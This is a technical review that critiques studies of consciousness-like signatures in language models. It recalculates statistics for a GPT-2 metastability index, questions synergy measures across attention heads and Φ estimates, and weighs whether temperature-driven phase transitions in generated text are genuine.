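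An analysis of variance, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, gave $F$ = 3.75 and $p$ = 0.008. By this calculation, the conditions account for 18% of the variance in the index. Ugail and Howard then compared reasoning with each of the other conditions, and only the difference from noisy sampling remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The difference from repetition had a $p$ of 0.026 before correction, and the differences from the two damaged models had $p$ values above 0.1.

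Ugail and Howard stress that the index describes formal properties of activations and does not measure consciousness or subjective experience.

### Statistics that don't match the table

These test results are inconsistent with the averages and standard errors in the table. For two independent groups, the $t$ statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. For reasoning and repetition, this is

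$$t = \frac{0.411-(-0.575)}{\sqrt{0.077^2+0.098^2}} \approx 7.9$$

but Ugail and Howard report 2.48.

| Reasoning compared with | $t$ calculated from the table | $t$ reported |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 7.9 | 2.48 |
| Noisy sampling | 6.1 | 4.98 |
| Pruned heads | 2.1 | 1.66 |
| Weight noise | 2.0 | 1.60 |

The table also implies an $F$ of about 22.6 instead of the reported 3.75, in which case the conditions would account for 56% of the variance. Ugail and Howard also report the interquartile range of the runs in each condition. These ranges match the table's standard errors well in four of the five conditions, and in the fifth, reasoning, the range is narrower than the standard error implies. The error is therefore more likely to be in the tests than in the table, but confirming this would require the original data.

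If the table is right, repetition and noisy sampling both differ clearly from reasoning, but the evidence that damage lowers the index is borderline. Repeating the calculation on five random selections of half the channels supports this. The average ranged from 0.196 to 0.405 for reasoning and from 0.183 to 0.364 for pruned heads. These ranges are nearly the same, and both are well above those for repetition and noisy sampling.

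### The metastability of unrelated channels

The chance level of metastability depends on the number of channels. Suppose that $N$ channels have independent phases, each equally likely to take any value. The tip of the average clock hand, whose length is $R$, is then a random point near the centre. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates each have mean 0 and variance $1/(2N)$, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/N$.

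With many channels, both coordinates are close to normally distributed. The distance from the centre, $R$, then follows what statisticians call a Rayleigh distribution, with a mean of $\sqrt{\pi/(4N)}$. Subtracting the square of this mean from the average of $R^2$ gives the variance, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}-\frac{\pi}{4N}} = \sqrt{\frac{4-\pi}{4N}} \approx \frac{0.463}{\sqrt{N}}$$

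For 128 channels this is 0.041. The values for GPT-2 are between 0.039 and 0.041.

Filtering makes the phases change slowly, so a 256-token recording contains only about 26 independent values of $R$. This lowers the expected result slightly, to about 0.040, and makes the value for a single run vary by roughly 0.005. Two averages of 15 runs would typically differ by about 0.002 by chance alone, which is the entire range in the table.

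Ugail and Howard interpret the value for reasoning as flexible coordination, and the lower values for the damaged models as a loss of flexibility. But none of the values is evidence that the channels were coordinated at all. The rescaling obscures this because it gives metastability half the weight in the index, however little metastability varies. The reasoning and pruned-head runs have almost the same tuned exponent, so their indices differ by 0.24 almost entirely because their metastability differs by about 0.002.

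Some coordinated systems would also score 0.04, so a value at the chance level doesn't prove that the channels were independent. The average of $R$ would help distinguish these cases, because it should be about 0.08 for 128 unrelated channels and higher if many of them share a rhythm, but the table gives only the standard deviation. Another test is to reduce the number of channels to 64, which should raise metastability to 0.058 if the channels are unrelated but leave it about the same if they all share a rhythm. Ugail and Howard recalculated the index with 64 channels, but the rescaled results don't show whether metastability rose.

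The software package *multiSyncPy* (Hudson, Wiltshire and Atzmueller, 2022) can be used to compare synchrony with chance. It includes a statistical test based on the order parameter and two ways of making surrogate data. For GPT-2, a researcher could build a surrogate by taking each channel from a different run. This would preserve each channel's rhythms and the filter's effect but remove any coordination within a run.

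Ugail and Howard also simulated 16-channel EEG in *A three-component dynamical index of consciousness-related neural organisation* (Ugail and Howard, 2026). The chance level of metastability for 16 channels is 0.116. A simulated non-conscious state with no coupling between channels scored 0.112, and simulated waking scored 0.242, about twice the chance level. Relative to chance, every GPT-2 condition resembles the uncoupled simulation.

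### What the exponent measures over 32 tokens

The other half of the index is meant to detect correlations over long periods. But Ugail and Howard used windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and over such a short range, correlations between neighbouring tokens can produce much the same exponent as long-range correlations.

For uncorrelated noise with a variance of 1, the average squared distance from the fitted line in a window of $w$ tokens is

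$$F^2(w) = \frac{w^2-4}{15w}$$

This is nearly proportional to $w$ in long windows but smaller in short ones, because a straight line fits a few points too well. Fitting an exponent to the four window lengths therefore gives about 0.56 for pure noise, instead of the ideal 0.5. A signal in which each value has a correlation of 0.4 with the next, and none with later values, gives about 0.73. GPT-2's exponents of 0.67 to 0.72 therefore show that its activations are not pure noise, but they don't show that correlations last for more than a token or two.

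The average exponent for repetition is 0.672, which would get a tuned score of 0.98, but the average tuned score for repetition is only 0.891. Some of those runs must have had exponents much further from 0.7, possibly because the model kept repeating as instructed in some runs but not in others.

This spread probably explains most of the low index in the repetition condition. Ugail and Howard attribute the low index mainly to reduced metastability. But the pruned-head runs had the same metastability as the repetition condition to three decimal places and an index of +0.167, so most of the gap between the two must come from the tuned exponent.

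Ugail and Howard's later work on brains also gives little support for the target of 0.7. In their July 2026 paper, which contains the 16-channel simulations, they found an average exponent of about 1.07 in real waking EEG and used a target of 0.35 for simulated EEG. A target of 0.35 would have given repetition the highest tuned score and reasoning nearly the lowest, based on the average exponents for GPT-2. Without an independent reason to prefer one target for a transformer, the order of the conditions partly reflects the choice of target.

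### How the changes reached the recorded blocks

Sampling temperature and the limit to the 50 or 200 most likely tokens affect only the choice of token after the last block. Even a reliable difference between the conditions would therefore not show that the recorded part of the network was working differently.

The damage can't directly affect the recorded activations either, because blocks 20 to 23 come after block 10 and their output for a token can't reach block 10 in the same pass.

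Attention doesn't provide a way around this, although it gives each block information about earlier tokens. When block 10 processes a new token, it uses the earlier tokens' states as they entered block 10, after passing only through the blocks below it. The damaged blocks also store information about earlier tokens, but only those blocks use it.

The only remaining route is through the generated text. Damage changes the scores for the next token, the model picks a different token, and that token enters the first block as input. If the damaged and intact models wrote the same text, all 128 channels would match at every token, apart from rounding errors. Replaying one text through both models would confirm this.

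Ugail and Howard therefore recorded the same undamaged blocks in every condition, as those blocks processed different text, so the results can't show that pruning impaired coordination inside them. This also weakens their comparison with minimally conscious patients, whose injuries can directly affect the brain areas that researchers record.

When Ugail and Howard used only the early blocks, 1 and 4, the index was 0.444 for the model with pruned heads and 0.196 for the intact model. Removing heads from blocks 20 to 23 can't have improved the dynamics of blocks 1 and 4, so the difference must come from the text or from chance. This result also contradicts their statement that reasoning ranked highest in both the early and the late blocks.

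Ugail and Howard acknowledge much of this. They describe the effects of damage as changes that spread through the altered text, and note that the conditions differ in vocabulary, predictability and repetition as well as in reasoning. They recommend recording from the damaged blocks and matching the predictability of the text. Until someone does this, the simplest reading is that the index distinguishes repetitive and scrambled text from ordinary text.

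### How well the index works in brains

The GPT-2 index is a shortened version of one the same researchers had designed for EEG. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (Ugail and Howard, 2025) introduced the original and tested it mainly on simulated signals. The only real EEG came from one person during one night's sleep.

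The original index has a third component, based on how the phase of slow rhythms relates to the strength of fast ones. Ugail and Howard left it out for GPT-2 because 256 tokens were too few to estimate it reliably.

Their July 2026 paper tested all three components on recordings from 30 healthy adults. The third component was one of the best at distinguishing waking from sleep, and metastability was the worst. When a waking metastability score was compared with a sleeping one, the waking score was higher only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, the recordings had just two channels, so they were a poor test of coordination across the brain.

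The full index was higher in waking than in sleep for all 30 people. Ugail and Howard point out that this partly follows from the method, because they set the target exponent at each person's waking value. A much simpler measure, the slope of the power spectrum, separated waking from sleep about equally well.

The index also did not distinguish REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, from N2, a stage of non-REM sleep. It averaged 0.502 in REM and 0.520 in N2. An index of consciousness should presumably be higher in REM, although people can dream in other stages too. So even in the brain, the evidence links the index more to being awake than to having experiences.

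### Persistent activity in a larger model

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the GPT-2 experiment or a version of it on a larger model. In the closest recent work, *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how the similarity between a model's activations at two places in a text depends on the distance between them. In Gemma 2 9B, which is about 26 times the size of GPT-2-medium, the similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers.

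Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that deeper layers represent more abstract features of the text, such as its topic, which stay the same over longer stretches. To test this, they trained a small transformer on artificial sentences built from a tree of hidden variables. Variables higher in the tree determine longer stretches of the sentence, down to a pair of tokens near the bottom. In the layer they analysed most closely, the persistence of these variables accounted for 55 to 95% of the measured correlation, depending on the distance between tokens. The correlations also developed in stages during training, with a new stage each time the model learned another level of the tree.

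Nobody knows the true hidden variables in language models trained on real text, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. Removing the persistent features weakened the correlations.

Gemma was reading existing text in these measurements, so correlations can fade slowly even when a model isn't generating text or reasoning about a problem. A high fluctuation exponent could mean that the text stays on one subject and the model keeps track of it. The artificial sentences show that this ability depends on training, but a theory of consciousness would have to explain why the ability matters.

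Cagnetta and Acevedo cite, as one possible link, work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which a model's dominant concept persisted most strongly in the middle layers. They see this persistence as support for a global workspace, but alone it is weak evidence because it doesn't show that the model broadcasts the concept.

### Clusters of tokens

In the proofs that simplified transformers are metastable, the word has its meaning from physics. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski et al., 2024) treats tokens as points on a sphere that attract one another through attention, with time corresponding to depth. The model's only parameter, $\beta$, is an inverse temperature that controls how strongly each token's attention concentrates on the tokens most like it. It is unrelated to sampling temperature.

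The points quickly gather into a few clusters, which stay almost unchanged for a very long time before merging into one. Geshkovski and colleagues consider this delay desirable, because a network can no longer represent differences between tokens once they have all become identical.

That model lets every token attend to every other, whereas in a language model each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds the same behaviour under this restriction. In one simulation, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters had hardly moved by time 500.

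Attention in both models follows a fixed rule. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) lets the rule change over time and compares a token to a small ball on a moving hill. In a version where a single number describes the token, that number ends up at 1 or −1, except on at most one path.

The neuroscientists' formula could give such a system a metastability of almost 0. While the clusters stay still, the agreement between tokens is constant, so its standard deviation is 0. The formula can also give a high value when no long-lived states exist. *Quantitative evaluation of simulated functional brain networks in graph theoretical analysis* notes that the simplest models of coupled oscillators aren't truly metastable, although researchers routinely measure their "metastability" by the standard deviation of $R$. In those models, $R$ varies most near the point where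 synchrony first appears, which is an effect of ordinary criticality.

The theorems about clusters therefore can't support a claim that GPT-2 has brain-like metastability. They also show that long-lived clusters can arise from attention alone, in a model with no trained weights, so finding such clusters across a language model's layers would not by itself show anything about what the model had learned.

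## Synergy and integration inside language models

Metastability measures whether channels move in and out of step, but not whether they carry the same or complementary information. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, separated the two in several families of language model. They found that the middle layers are the most synergistic, that this pattern appears during training, and that damaging the most synergistic parts harms performance most. These results connect synergy with competence, but the connection with consciousness rests on a resemblance to human brains. Part of the pattern could also come from components that don't influence one another.

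### Dividing up the information in a pair of series

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Besides redundancy and synergy, this includes unique information, which only one of the sources carries.

Neural complexity doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy, so it gives three copies of a bit the same score as two bits and their XOR. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, attribute the problem to ambiguous terms. "Integration" can mean that parts act as one (redundancy) or that they complement each other (synergy), and "differentiation" can mean unique information or synergy. Synergy is the only kind of information that counts as both integration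 and differentiation, so it is a natural candidate for the balance between them that the dynamic core hypothesis describes.

Integrated information decomposition applies the same idea to change over time. The sources are the present values of two series, and the target is the next value of both:

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\, X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

Each of the four kinds of information can stay the same or turn into another kind, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, unique information becomes redundant if one unit copies another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of the 16 parts, redundancy that stays redundant and synergy that stays synergistic.

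The basic decomposition has four unknowns but only three equations, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice, minimum mutual information (MMI), compares how much information each of the two sources provides about the target on its own and takes the smaller amount. The choice matters even for an AND gate with two random inputs. Riedl and Rosas calculate a synergy of 0.31 bits with a definition based on data privacy, whereas MMI gives 0.5 bits. They note that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no single definition suits every purpose.

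### Synergy across the layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave 60 prompts to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families, ten for each of six kinds of task: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative writing and social understanding. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt, and at every token the researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which has many small sub-networks called experts and uses only some of them for each token, they recorded the experts instead of the heads.

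They then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged the results over prompts. A head's synergy and redundancy are the averages of these values over all the pairs it belongs to. Finally, they ranked the heads on each measure and subtracted one rank from the other.

In every family, the middle layers had the highest average rank and the early and late layers had the lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core. Because the score is a difference between ranks, it compares heads only with others in the same model. A model in which every pair was mainly redundant would still have top-ranked heads, so the ranks don't show that synergy exceeds redundancy in the core.

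The researchers also treated the pairwise values as links in a network. The synergy network had shorter paths between its nodes, and the redundancy network split more clearly into separate groups. Andrea Luppi and colleagues had reported both features in human brains in 2022, using the same two parts of the decomposition.

### Independent heads can look synergistic

Riedl and Rosas warn that MMI can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. In a decomposition over time, this error also inflates persistent synergy. The table shows MMI results for three pairs of units, in bits.

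| Pair of units | Information about the next state | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the same random bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both change at random, but whether they match stays the same | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each keeps its own random bit, with no contact between them | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two results are sensible, but the third is not. Each unit in that pair provides 1 bit of information about the pair's next state, so MMI counts 1 bit as shared, although the two bits are unrelated. The sixteen parts must still add up to 2 bits. Four of them are −1, and persistent synergy is 2, twice its value for the truly synergistic pair.

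For any two independent units, noisy or not, the result is

$$\text{Syn}\to\text{Syn} = 2\min\left[I(X^1_t;X^1_{t+1}),\; I(X^2_t;X^2_{t+1})\right]$$

which depends only on how well each unit predicts itself. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe an older definition of redundancy, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI, but both definitions give the values in the table.

Heads could therefore rank as synergistic because their outputs change slowly and independently. This might also explain the shape of the synergy network, since links that depend only on each head's own persistence don't form separate groups. But persistence alone can't explain why the middle layers rank above the late ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that activations in Gemma 2 persist longer in deeper layers, which would favour the late layers. The outputs of the late heads would also have to change together,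 so that redundancy lowered their rank.

A null model could settle this by pairing each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt, which would preserve each head's persistence but remove any interaction. Riedl and Rosas recommend similar controls that shuffle blocks of a series, and they list the need for a null model as a limitation of pairwise studies of language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison.

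### What pairs and lengths leave out

The recorded series contains the length of an attention head's output vector at each token, but not its direction. If a head wrote "Paris" into the residual stream at one token and "London" at the next, with equally long vectors, the series would have the same value at both tokens.

The length also depends on how narrowly the head attends. The output is a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, and an average of 25 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a fifth as long as each of them. The series may therefore partly reflect changes in how widely the head spreads its attention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification. They also left out the parts of each layer that process each token separately, which hold many of a transformer's weights.

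Measuring heads in pairs can also miss synergy. Suppose three heads switch on and off at random, except that the number that are on stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. The current state of all three gives 1 bit of information about their next state, but the state of any two gives none. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, so a study of hundreds of heads has to use pairs or a summary such as O-information.

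### How the pattern develops in training

To test whether the architecture alone produces the pattern, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured Pythia-1B, a model whose developers saved copies throughout training. The earliest copies showed no consistent difference between layers. The peak in the middle layers appeared gradually and then stabilised.

The layers and heads were the same throughout, which rules out the simplest architectural explanation. But the text probably changed along with the weights. The study generally has each model generate its own response, and the researchers mention no different procedure for the saved copies. An early copy produces incoherent or repetitive text, so its heads would have been processing very different material from those of the finished model.

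Having every checkpoint read the same 100 tokens would solve this problem. If the peak still appeared gradually over training, the weights would be responsible. Having the finished model read text written by an early checkpoint would also show whether poor text alone removes the peak.

### Removing, disturbing and training the heads

The interventions are better evidence that the ranking identifies something important. In the first, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the next-token probabilities differed from the intact model's. The intact and altered models processed the same text, written by the intact model, so differences in text could not affect the result. Removing heads in this order changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order. The same was true of DeepSeek's experts.

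The second experiment added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in the most synergistic quarter of heads, less with noise in random heads, and least with noise in the most redundant heads.

For the third, they trained only half the attention heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the runs, was about 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant ones. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly.

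A $g$ of 5.0 can reflect a small gain in accuracy if the runs hardly vary. With a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across runs, for example, it would mean a gain of only about 2 points. With five runs per group, a $g$ of 1.4 corresponds to a $p$ value of about 0.04, so the advantage over random heads is only just significant. The researchers also took each run's best result from several late checkpoints.

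They suggest that reinforcement learning teaches skills that generalise, whereas supervised training encourages memorisation, which could happen anywhere in the network. They did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the results. A non-significant difference between groups of five runs is also weak evidence that the choice of heads doesn't matter under supervised training.

A more serious problem for all three experiments is that synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. Removing many heads from neighbouring layers could do more damage than removing the same number from across the network, and the middle layers might be the best to train for mathematics. A fair comparison would match each synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer. If the synergistic heads still mattered more, their position would not explain the effect.

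Several earlier studies found that removing middle layers from a language model causes little loss of performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies used tasks that need little integration. However, their own removal experiment found large effects on easy prompts, such as correcting "He go to school every day" and subtracting 5 apples from 15. The disagreement may instead come from what the researchers removed or how they measured the damage.

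### Competence or consciousness

The case for linking synergy to consciousness comes from brain studies cited by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Luppi and colleagues found that synergy in the human brain is highest in networks associated with complex thought, while sensory and motor areas show more redundancy. In a 2024 paper, they reported that high-synergy regions are especially vulnerable when people lose consciousness through brain injury or drugs. They interpret these regions as a workspace where different streams of information come together.

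The brain studies compared states of consciousness, whereas the language-model study compared layers and had no condition equivalent to anaesthesia. Its outcomes were next-token probabilities and scores on mathematics problems. Synergistic brain regions also support reasoning, so a resemblance to them could reflect competence alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret their results mainly in terms of intelligence.

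The resemblance could also come from the layout of a language model rather than from any deeper similarity. Heads near the input all respond to the latest word, and heads near the output all help to choose the next one, so we would expect redundancy in both groups. Many systems that turn an input into an output in stages might show the same pattern.

Synergy between attention heads would be relevant to global workspace theory only if the synergistic heads acted as a workspace, competing for limited capacity and broadcasting the result to the rest of the network. Synergy between pairs of heads does not establish that they do either.

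Riedl and Rosas argue for the method on grounds that don't depend on consciousness. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task, which would make loose claims about emergence testable. Rosas also worked on the language-model study, so the endorsement isn't independent. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which timescale to use or how to define redundancy. They also note that estimates from limited data tend to overstate synergy, and that synergy in recorded activity doesn't prove that the parts interact causally.

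Riedl and Rosas also report that more synergy isn't always better. In an experiment with groups of ten language-model agents, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did. They expect reasoning models to need less synergy within each pass through the network than ordinary models, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps. If so, a more capable model would have a lower score, contrary to the usual expectation. They suggest testing this with the synergy ranks, but the test would need the actual amounts of synergy, because the difference between two rankings of the same heads averages zero in every model.

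### Φ calculated from representations

In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) tried to apply integrated information theory itself. Li gave four models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families people's answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. Li reasoned that a better answer should reflect a more integrated experience in the person who gave it. If the models' representations captured that experience, their representations of better answers should have higher Φ.

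Calculating Φ required drastic simplification:

1. Li combined each answer with its question by replacing every token of the answer with a weighted average of the question's representations.
2. Several answers with the same score were joined into one series. Where there were too few, Li had other language models write variations.
3. A statistical method, principal component analysis, reduced the 4,096 or 8,192 numbers per token to four.
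4. Each of the four became a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it was above its average, which left 16 possible states.
5. Li counted how often each state followed each other state and calculated Φ from the resulting table.

The table has 256 entries, but the series were limited to about 1,000 tokens, so each entry had on average at most about four observations. More importantly, the table describes which states followed one another as the text progressed. The next state depends largely on the next word, which the four numbers don't cause. The result is therefore not the Φ of the language model, and under integrated information theory Φ would in any case be a property of the hardware.

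Li set three criteria. Better answers had to have higher average Φ on more than 80% of a test's questions, the difference had to be statistically significant, and Φ had to predict the scores better than a simple summary of the first and last tokens. When Li varied the order of the joined answers, no case met all three. The simple summary usually predicted the scores better than any measure from the theory.

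A few cases met the first two criteria, but chance could explain them. If Φ had no relation to the scores, a test with 12 questions would still pass the 80% rule about 2% of the time, and one with 13 about 1% of the time. Li's analysis of layers covered 416 combinations of task, model, layer and version of the theory, of which four passed.

Two cases met all three criteria when Li instead shuffled the order of the numbers in each representation. Both came from the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B on one test. Li calls this a tentative indication of consciousness in the representations, but the shuffle is a poor control. If the shuffle was the same for every token, principal component analysis would produce the same four series as before, apart from possible reversals of sign. If it differed between answers, it would have mixed up unrelated numbers. Both cases also came from the newer version of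 the theory, under which the software failed to calculate Φ more often for Mixtral than for any other model.

### Predicting a model's own hidden states

A measure with no connection to consciousness science does better at tracking how demanding a task is. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, inserted an extra layer into the middle of a network. It compresses the state $h_t$ at each token into a short code $z_t$, while a second component tries to predict that code from earlier ones. The score is the amount of information in the code that the prediction missed:

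$$L_{\text{PHi}}(t) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the code given the current state, $p$ is the predicted distribution, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. Training minimises this score together with the error in predicting the next token, so the code tends to keep only what helps predict later tokens. Random text is hard to predict but contains nothing that helps predict later tokens, so it scores low on this measure, although its Lempel-Ziv complexity is high.

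Herrmann and colleagues first trained small networks on four kinds of sequence. The score was high only when the network had to infer the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language from examples. It was low for memorised sequences, memorised languages and random tokens, in both a transformer and a recurrent network. After controlling for how hard the tokens were to predict, the researchers found a correlation of 0.37 between the score and the complexity of the rules among unfamiliar languages.

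They then added the layer to an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Unfamiliar literature and computer code scored higher than software licences, multiplication tables and shuffled words. This contrast is somewhat weaker evidence because they focused on the positions in the network where the tasks differed most. The correlation with the difficulty of MATH problems was only 0.079, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variance.

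The score also helped to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the same model produced one correct and one incorrect solution, the one with the higher score was more likely to be correct. But choosing the solution whose tokens were more predictable to the model was already right 71% of the time.

The measure's score rises when a random sequence occurs twice, because the network has to use the first occurrence to predict the second, even though the task is only copying. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit their aim of measuring interesting computation.

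This score could serve as a control for the synergy studies. If synergy rises on harder tasks only as much as hidden-state unpredictability does, the demands of the task are enough to explain the increase without a theory of consciousness.

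## How temperature, text statistics and analysis choices can produce the same signatures

Power laws, long-range correlations and sudden changes of behaviour also occur in systems that are not critical. Language itself has power-law correlations, a slowly changing input can make unconnected units produce avalanches like those of a critical network, and some analysis methods produce apparent power laws from noise. Researchers need to rule out these explanations before they treat a score as evidence about a language model's dynamics, let alone about consciousness.

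### A phase transition in generated text

The most direct evidence that language models have a critical temperature comes from *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026). They generated 10,000 texts at each temperature, mainly with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one point in a text predicted another further on.

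At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation levelled off above zero, and at 1.6 it faded quickly. At 1, it decayed as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2, which is so slow that about a quarter of the correlation remains when the distance is 1,000 times as long.

Nakaishi and colleagues also calculated

$$\tau = N\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $m$ is the share of proper nouns in a text of $N$ words and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is its variance across texts. This quantity adds up the correlations at all distances. Below a temperature of about 1, it grew in proportion to $N$, and above 1 it levelled off. They conclude that a phase transition separates repetitive text from incomprehensible text. The results were similar for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for GPT-2 models trained on five languages other than English, and for an analysis that recorded only which characters were spaces.

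A persistent topic could produce part of this pattern. Suppose half the texts are news stories in which 10% of words are proper nouns, and half are essays in which 2% are. The variance of this proportion across texts is then at least 0.0016, so $\tau$ is at least 1.6 for texts of 1,000 words and 16 for texts of 10,000, even if the words within each text are independent. The mixture of film reviews in the LSTM study has the same effect. Nakaishi and colleagues gave the model only a marker for the start of a text, so it could produce any kind of document. Starting every text with the same long passage would reduce this variation.

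They also found that the model fitted real text best at a temperature of 1, and inferred that natural language is itself critical. But training adjusts a model to fit real text at that temperature, so the best fit would be near 1 wherever the transition occurred. This doesn't explain why the transition also occurs near 1.

The transition was absent in a network with random weights and appeared at about training step 128 of 143,000. At that stage, most texts generated at a temperature of 0.6 repeated a single token, as in "the the the". More complex repetition, with many different periods, developed only after about 1,000 steps. The signature therefore depends on training but doesn't require a model that can write sensible text.

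### A grammar with power laws at every temperature

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, replaced the neural network with an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol, and each symbol produces two in the next round, giving 1,024 tokens after ten rounds. There are 16 possible symbols, and fixed probabilities determine which pair each one produces. Kühn and Rosenow could calculate the exact probability of every possible next token after any opening.

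They adjusted these probabilities with a sampling temperature, as language model software does, and generated 20 million texts at each setting. Then they measured the mutual information between the last token and each earlier one, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. This information fell with distance roughly as a power law at every temperature they tested. Raising the temperature gradually weakened the correlations and made their decay steeper. The correlations never levelled off at a positive value or switched clearly to exponential decay.

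The tree structure explains why. The last token and its neighbour come from the same symbol, so two links of the tree join them. A token 2 or 3 places back is four links away, one 4 to 7 places back is six links away, and one 512 to 1,023 places back is only 20 links away. Every doubling of the distance adds two links. If each link multiplies the correlation by $q$, the correlation between tokens $r$ places apart is roughly

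$$\rho(r) \approx q^{2\log_2 r} = r^{-\eta}, \qquad \eta = -2\log_2 q$$

The correlation falls exponentially with the number of links but as a power law with the number of tokens. With $q = 0.9$, it is still 0.12 across 20 links. If each token depended directly only on the one before, the correlation would be less than $10^{-23}$ after 512 tokens. Temperature changes $q$, and so the exponent, but not the form of the decay. Kühn and Rosenow caution that this argument comes from a simplified model of magnets on a tree, whose temperature differs from a sampling temperature.

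In the same simplified model, summing correlations can make a gradual change look like a sudden switch. The sum grows with length as $N^{1-\eta}$ if $\eta$ is below 1 and levels off if $\eta$ is above 1. It would grow without limit at $q = 0.9$ ($\eta = 0.30$) and level off at $q = 0.6$ ($\eta = 1.47$), although the correlations decay as a power law in both cases. The levelling off of $\tau$ in Pythia's high-temperature texts therefore does not prove that their correlations decay exponentially. Nakaishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether the decay is exponential. The positive plateau at low temperatures is stronger evidence for a transition, because the grammar produced nothing like it.

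The grammar study also has weak points. At high temperatures, the mutual information fell to the level of sampling noise so quickly that as few as three of the ten levels of distance were usable, and many curves fit three points well. At the lowest temperatures, a power law fitted only slightly better than an exponential. Real language also doesn't follow one fixed tree. Kühn and Rosenow accept that trained models may have a genuine phase transition, but they show that power-law correlations don't require one.

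### Sudden changes without correlations

Output can also change rapidly with temperature even when words don't influence one another. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) gave a 70-million-parameter Pythia model the opening of a sentence and measured how fast the probabilities of its ten-token continuations changed with temperature. The change was fastest near 0.02 and near 0.5. They describe the change near 0.5 as more like a crossover, which is rapid but smooth, than a true phase transition. They found a similar change in a basic model that picks words by their overall frequency and ignores the surrounding words.

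A simple calculation illustrates how this happens. Suppose that one word has a logit 10 higher than each of 20,000 others, and that the model draws every word independently. The favoured word makes up 93% of the text at a temperature of 0.8, 52% at 1 and 17% at 1.2, so the text changes from repetitive to jumbled as the temperature rises. The change happens near 1 because the favoured word is then about 22,000 times as likely as each alternative, which roughly matches the number of alternatives.

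Independent words have no correlations at any temperature, so this can't account for the power law that Nakaishi and colleagues found. But it means that a sharp change in a summary of the output is weak evidence of a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) reports such a change in an energy-like quantity based on the similarity between token vectors. The change occurred near a temperature of 1.2 in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The temperature was the same for every size of model, which would be expected if the vocabulary and the training text determined it.

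### What would settle the question

Longer texts would help distinguish a true phase transition, which becomes sharper as texts get longer, from a crossover, which keeps roughly the same width. Researchers could also calculate $\tau$ for the grammar and mutual information for Pythia, since the two studies used different statistics.

The most informative experiment would be to train a transformer on text from the grammar and compare its output with exact samples at each temperature. If only the transformer's text had a plateau at low temperatures, the plateau would come from something the network had learned imperfectly. If neither had one, Pythia's plateau would more likely come from features of natural language that the grammar lacks.

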